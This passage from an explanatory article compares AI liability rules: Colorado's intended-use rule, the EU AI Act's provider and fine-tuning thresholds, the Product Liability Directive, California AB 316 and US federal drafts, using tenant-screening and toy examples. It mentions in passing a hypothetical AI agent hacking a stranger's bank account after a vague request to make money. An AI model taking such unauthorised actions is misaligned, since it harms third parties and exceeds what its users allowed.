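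She can also have false information corrected, such as the namesake's eviction, but she cannot demand a different score. She can ask for a human review, which the landlord must provide if it is "commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision, must look at the underlying evidence and must not simply default to the score, which a letting clerk with four hundred scores to approve by Friday could not manage.

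The landlord's notice may still come too late for her if it arrives on the thirtieth day, just as OpenAI's default logs expire. Colorado requires developers and deployers to keep records for three years, but only those they reasonably need to show that they obeyed the law, such as version numbers and notices. These records may not include the information the model received about her.

She cannot sue over a missing notice or a careless review, because only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a problem before acting. The legislature gave the state's law department only $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming that work on a law covering hiring, lending and renting statewide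 would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The European Union's AI Act places most of its duties on the provider, roughly whoever develops a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name. The Act treats models and systems separately. *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, a paper from the software industry group BSA, compares the model to an engine and the system to the whole car.

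The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The list of these systems does not mention private letting, but a tenant-screening tool that scores people partly on their credit files would probably qualify. Its provider must manage the risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the instructions and assign oversight to someone competent. In the tenancy case, the software firm would be the provider because it built and sells the tool.

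Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. A landlord who pasted applicants' credit files into a general chatbot and asked it to rank the applicants could therefore take on a software manufacturer's testing and documentation duties. A landlord with forty flats is unlikely to know about these duties, let alone fulfil them.

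The chatbot's developer would then no longer count as the provider of that system. It would still have to give the new provider information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. But as in Colorado, the developer's marketing counts, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by the provider's promotional and sales materials. A developer that advertised its chatbot for ranking tenants by credit could not claim that the landlord came up with that use.

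Article 25 gives a regulator one company to question about each system, which helps when many companies contributed. But it may also move the duties from a company that could carry them out to one that cannot.

A separate rule applies to fine-tuning general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who fine-tunes such a model becomes the provider of the modified model when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The guidelines do not bind the courts.

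Almost no fine-tuner comes close to that threshold. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, so the threshold would be a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴. If the software firm fine-tuned that model on 100 million tokens of landlords' past decisions, it would use about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or one fifty-thousandth of the threshold.

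If the firm could neither find out nor estimate how much computing the original model took, the guidelines would substitute a fixed threshold, which for a model of this size is about 3.3 × 10²². That is about 60 times lower than the threshold based on the actual figure, so a developer that keeps its training figures secret lowers the point at which its customers become providers. The software firm would still be far below the fixed threshold.

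A threshold based on computing power is easy to apply and spares small firms a good deal of paperwork. But it measures how much computing a modification uses rather than how it changes the model. The deepfake variants of image models made with 20 pictures and 15 minutes of computing would fall far below the threshold, and fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards could too.

Developers of general-purpose models have had their own duties since August 2025. They must document how they built the model, tell companies that build on it what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that knew its model confused people who share a name would struggle to justify not telling the software firm. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and the developer must also test it for such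 risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

Open-source developers do not have to supply technical documentation, or information for companies that build on their model, unless the model poses a systemic risk. To qualify, they must publish the weights under a free and open-source licence. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that require large users to get separate permission. This seems to rule out Llama's licence, since companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's consent. A company that downloads an exempt model may therefore have to test it to find its limits.

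The high-risk duties are law but do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Until the duties apply, the software firm can get information from the model's developer but has none of the duties that would require it to use that information to protect tenants.

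### Liability for defective software

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, an injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her, but she doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless, as she would in a negligence claim. The directive applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. A company that makes a defective component can be liable alongside the company that makes the finished product, and the victim can collect the whole award from either.

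A court judging whether a product is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, not only the use its maker intended. A written ban on a use therefore protects the maker much less than it would in Colorado. For example, if children predictably talk to a toy, printing "adults only" on the box gives the toymaker little protection.

Suppose a child in France is burned after a talking bear explains how to light matches. The toymaker would be liable if the bear was defective. If the toymaker was outside the EU, the family could sue the importer. They could also sue the company that supplied the model, if the model was defective. That company could argue that its model, which was meant for adults, was not defective and that the toymaker's design was at fault, a defence similar to DuPont's over the jaw implants.

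Two further rules discourage a developer from disclaiming knowledge. If a developer refuses a court's order to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. A manufacturer that can still update its software remains responsible for defects that appear after the sale because of an update, or because it failed to supply one needed for safety. The second rule follows the principle that responsibility should go with control, since an API developer can change its model long after the toy is sold.

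But the directive would not compensate the applicant who was refused a flat, because it does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss. It covers death, injury (such as a burn or medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data.

The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in other claims about AI, but withdrew it in 2025. For *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Italian MEP Brando Benifei about the resulting gaps and the case for a new European law.

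The Product Liability Directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A university's open-source model would normally qualify. It is less clear whether a model qualifies if a company gives it away to attract customers to its other products. If the exclusion applies, a toymaker that builds the model into a teddy bear is still liable for the model's defects. Because the toymaker chose the model and could have tested it, this is reasonable as long as it can pay compensation.

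The table compares the laws that legislatures have already passed.

| Law | Applies from | When a developer is responsible | Value of a written ban | Open-source models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 (discrimination claims) | 1 January 2027 | When it intended, marketed, configured or contracted for the use | High, if its sales and contracts match | No special rule |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025 | When it puts the model on the market | Low for particular uses | Fewer duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk |
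| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 and August 2028 | When it provides a system for a high-risk purpose | High, if its marketing matches | No exemption |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 | When its defective product or component causes a listed kind of harm | Low where the use is foreseeable | Outside the law if non-commercial |
| California AB 316 | 1 January 2026 | Unchanged, but it loses one defence | Unchanged | No special rule |

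### Unintended actions

California's AB 316, the shortest of these laws, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Under it, the developer in the tenancy case could not defend itself by saying that the model had autonomously treated two people as one.

AB 316 stops companies from blaming the AI, but the developer could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that its model did not cause it, or that somebody else, such as another company, was more at fault. The law also does not settle what jurors should do with the share of fault they would have given the AI. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, some mock jurors moved that share to the victim.

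In Colorado, a developer is not liable for discrimination when a deployer's use was unintended. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the US Congress, would go further by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

The two rules could coexist, because one covers what a customer does and the other covers what a model does. An AI agent that hacks a stranger's bank account after a vague request to make money would clearly fall under the SAFE AI Act. A wrong tenant score is a less clear case, because the model did the task the software firm gave it, but did it badly.

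The draft is far from taking effect. It has one Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. Its sponsors want it to set a minimum standard that states could exceed, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft in September would instead have combined a duty of care for AI companies with a rule overriding state AI laws.

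Other federal proposals would change who can sue:

- Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI systems. A summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee lists defective design and failure to warn among the grounds on which private people, as well as federal and state attorneys general, could sue.
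- The RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits if they published their models' known failures and updated that information within 30 days of finding a new flaw. VentureBeat reported that doctors and lawyers who used the models would remain liable to their own patients and clients.

The RISE Act would address the fear that honest warnings will become evidence in court by removing the developer's liability, but a developer that disclosed a serious fault would then have less financial reason to fix it. Removing liability in exchange for disclosure makes most sense where the user is an insured professional who can act on the warning, while a letting clerk is in a much weaker position.

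### Who should carry the risk

BSA wants each company's duties to match its role. It argues in its paper that a developer knows how it trained a model but generally not how customers use it, while a deployer knows how it uses the model but not how the model was trained. BSA places the integrator between them, as a company that builds a model into a product for other companies, as the software firm did. It compares this division to the one between controllers and processors in privacy law.

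This is a sensible way to assign tasks, since only the landlord can telephone the applicant and only the developer can retrain the model. BSA's three roles also fit the tenancy case better than Colorado's two. But the argument assumes that what each company knows is fixed, when a developer that sells access through an API could ask its customers what they are building. BSA's paper also covers duties, not compensation, and well-designed roles do not help a victim if the deployer has no money to pay damages.

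Advocates of developer liability start with the victim's interests. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, has drafted a template bill for states that would treat the developer of a frontier model (one of the most advanced) as its manufacturer. The developer would lose that status only if a third party altered the model both substantially and unforeseeably. Removing a model's safeguards may be a substantial change, but it is easy to foresee, so the developer would probably remain liable. Developers, distributors and deployers could each be liable for the full damages, and the bill would void contracts that shifted a frontier developer's liability onto other businesses.

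If a court applied that bill to the $100,000 loss and found the model defective, the applicant could collect the full amount from the developer. The developer would then bear the cost of the letting company's insolvency, which gives it a reason to check whether its customers can pay for the harm they might cause. The developer may also turn away small customers that have done nothing wrong.

A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute would make a developer that releases a model's weights strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any later version or use of the model. It would exempt deployers, universities and ordinary users from this strict liability, though people could still sue them for negligence.

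Critics reply that this punishes developers for what strangers do. Alliance for the Future's *The Wrong Fix*, written against New York's RAISE Act, compares such rules to making a car company liable whenever a criminal misuses its cars. The comparison is a good argument against liability for every misuse, but a weaker one against liability for foreseeable harm. Since the late 1960s, American courts have expected car makers to design for collisions, which are foreseeable even though they aren't a car's intended use.

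Defenders of open models have a better argument about control. A developer cannot recall a released model, so for five years it would carry a risk that it could do little to reduce. A company with large assets might stop releasing models, and researchers and small firms would lose access to useful new ones. Developers abroad might keep releasing theirs, since a state court would struggle to collect from DeepSeek or Moonshot. Dean W. Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has drafted a federal statute that would set national rules for developers and leave the states to regulate uses. In the draft, he warns that differing state rules on developers would be especially hard on start-ups and open-source communities.

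The advocates can answer that the developer had full control before it released the weights, and that liability would make it take the risk seriously at that point. This argument is persuasive when tests have shown that a model can help someone cause a disaster, but much less so for ordinary harms such as a wrong tenant score, where the software firm can test the tool and correct it.

Some senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

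### Before the first cases

The wording of these laws shows whom a legislature meant to hold responsible, but not whether companies will take more care. Developers could comply with Colorado's intended-use rule by testing their models for tenant screening or by adding a line to their usage policies, but only the testing would make tenants safer.

Courts have also yet to interpret several of the most important terms. Nobody knows how a Colorado court will treat a developer that forbids a use but keeps supplying a customer it knows is ignoring the ban. European courts will have to decide when a free model is a commercial product, and when a model is defective if the same request can produce a good answer one day and a bad one the next. The European rulings could take years, because someone must first be harmed by a product that went on sale after 9 December 2026.

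Colorado may also start enforcing its law late. Before Polis signed the replacement law, a federal court barred the attorney general from acting on violations of the old law or its successor that occur before the court rules on xAI's next request to block enforcement, or within two weeks after that ruling. If the court has not ruled by January, the state could not penalize companies for violations of the new law that occur in the meantime.

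Each January, starting in 2028, the attorney general must tell the legislature how many actions the office has brought against developers and against deployers. These figures would be some of the first official evidence of how such a division works. But the reporting requirement expires on 1 January 2030, so it will produce only two reports. If they list no actions against developers, the reason could be that developers obeyed the law, that the attorney general's enforcement staff, equal to two-fifths of one employee, was occupied with landlords, or that the statute left developers with very little to violate. The reports need not count discrimination lawsuits that applicants bring themselves, which are the cases that will test the intended-use rule.
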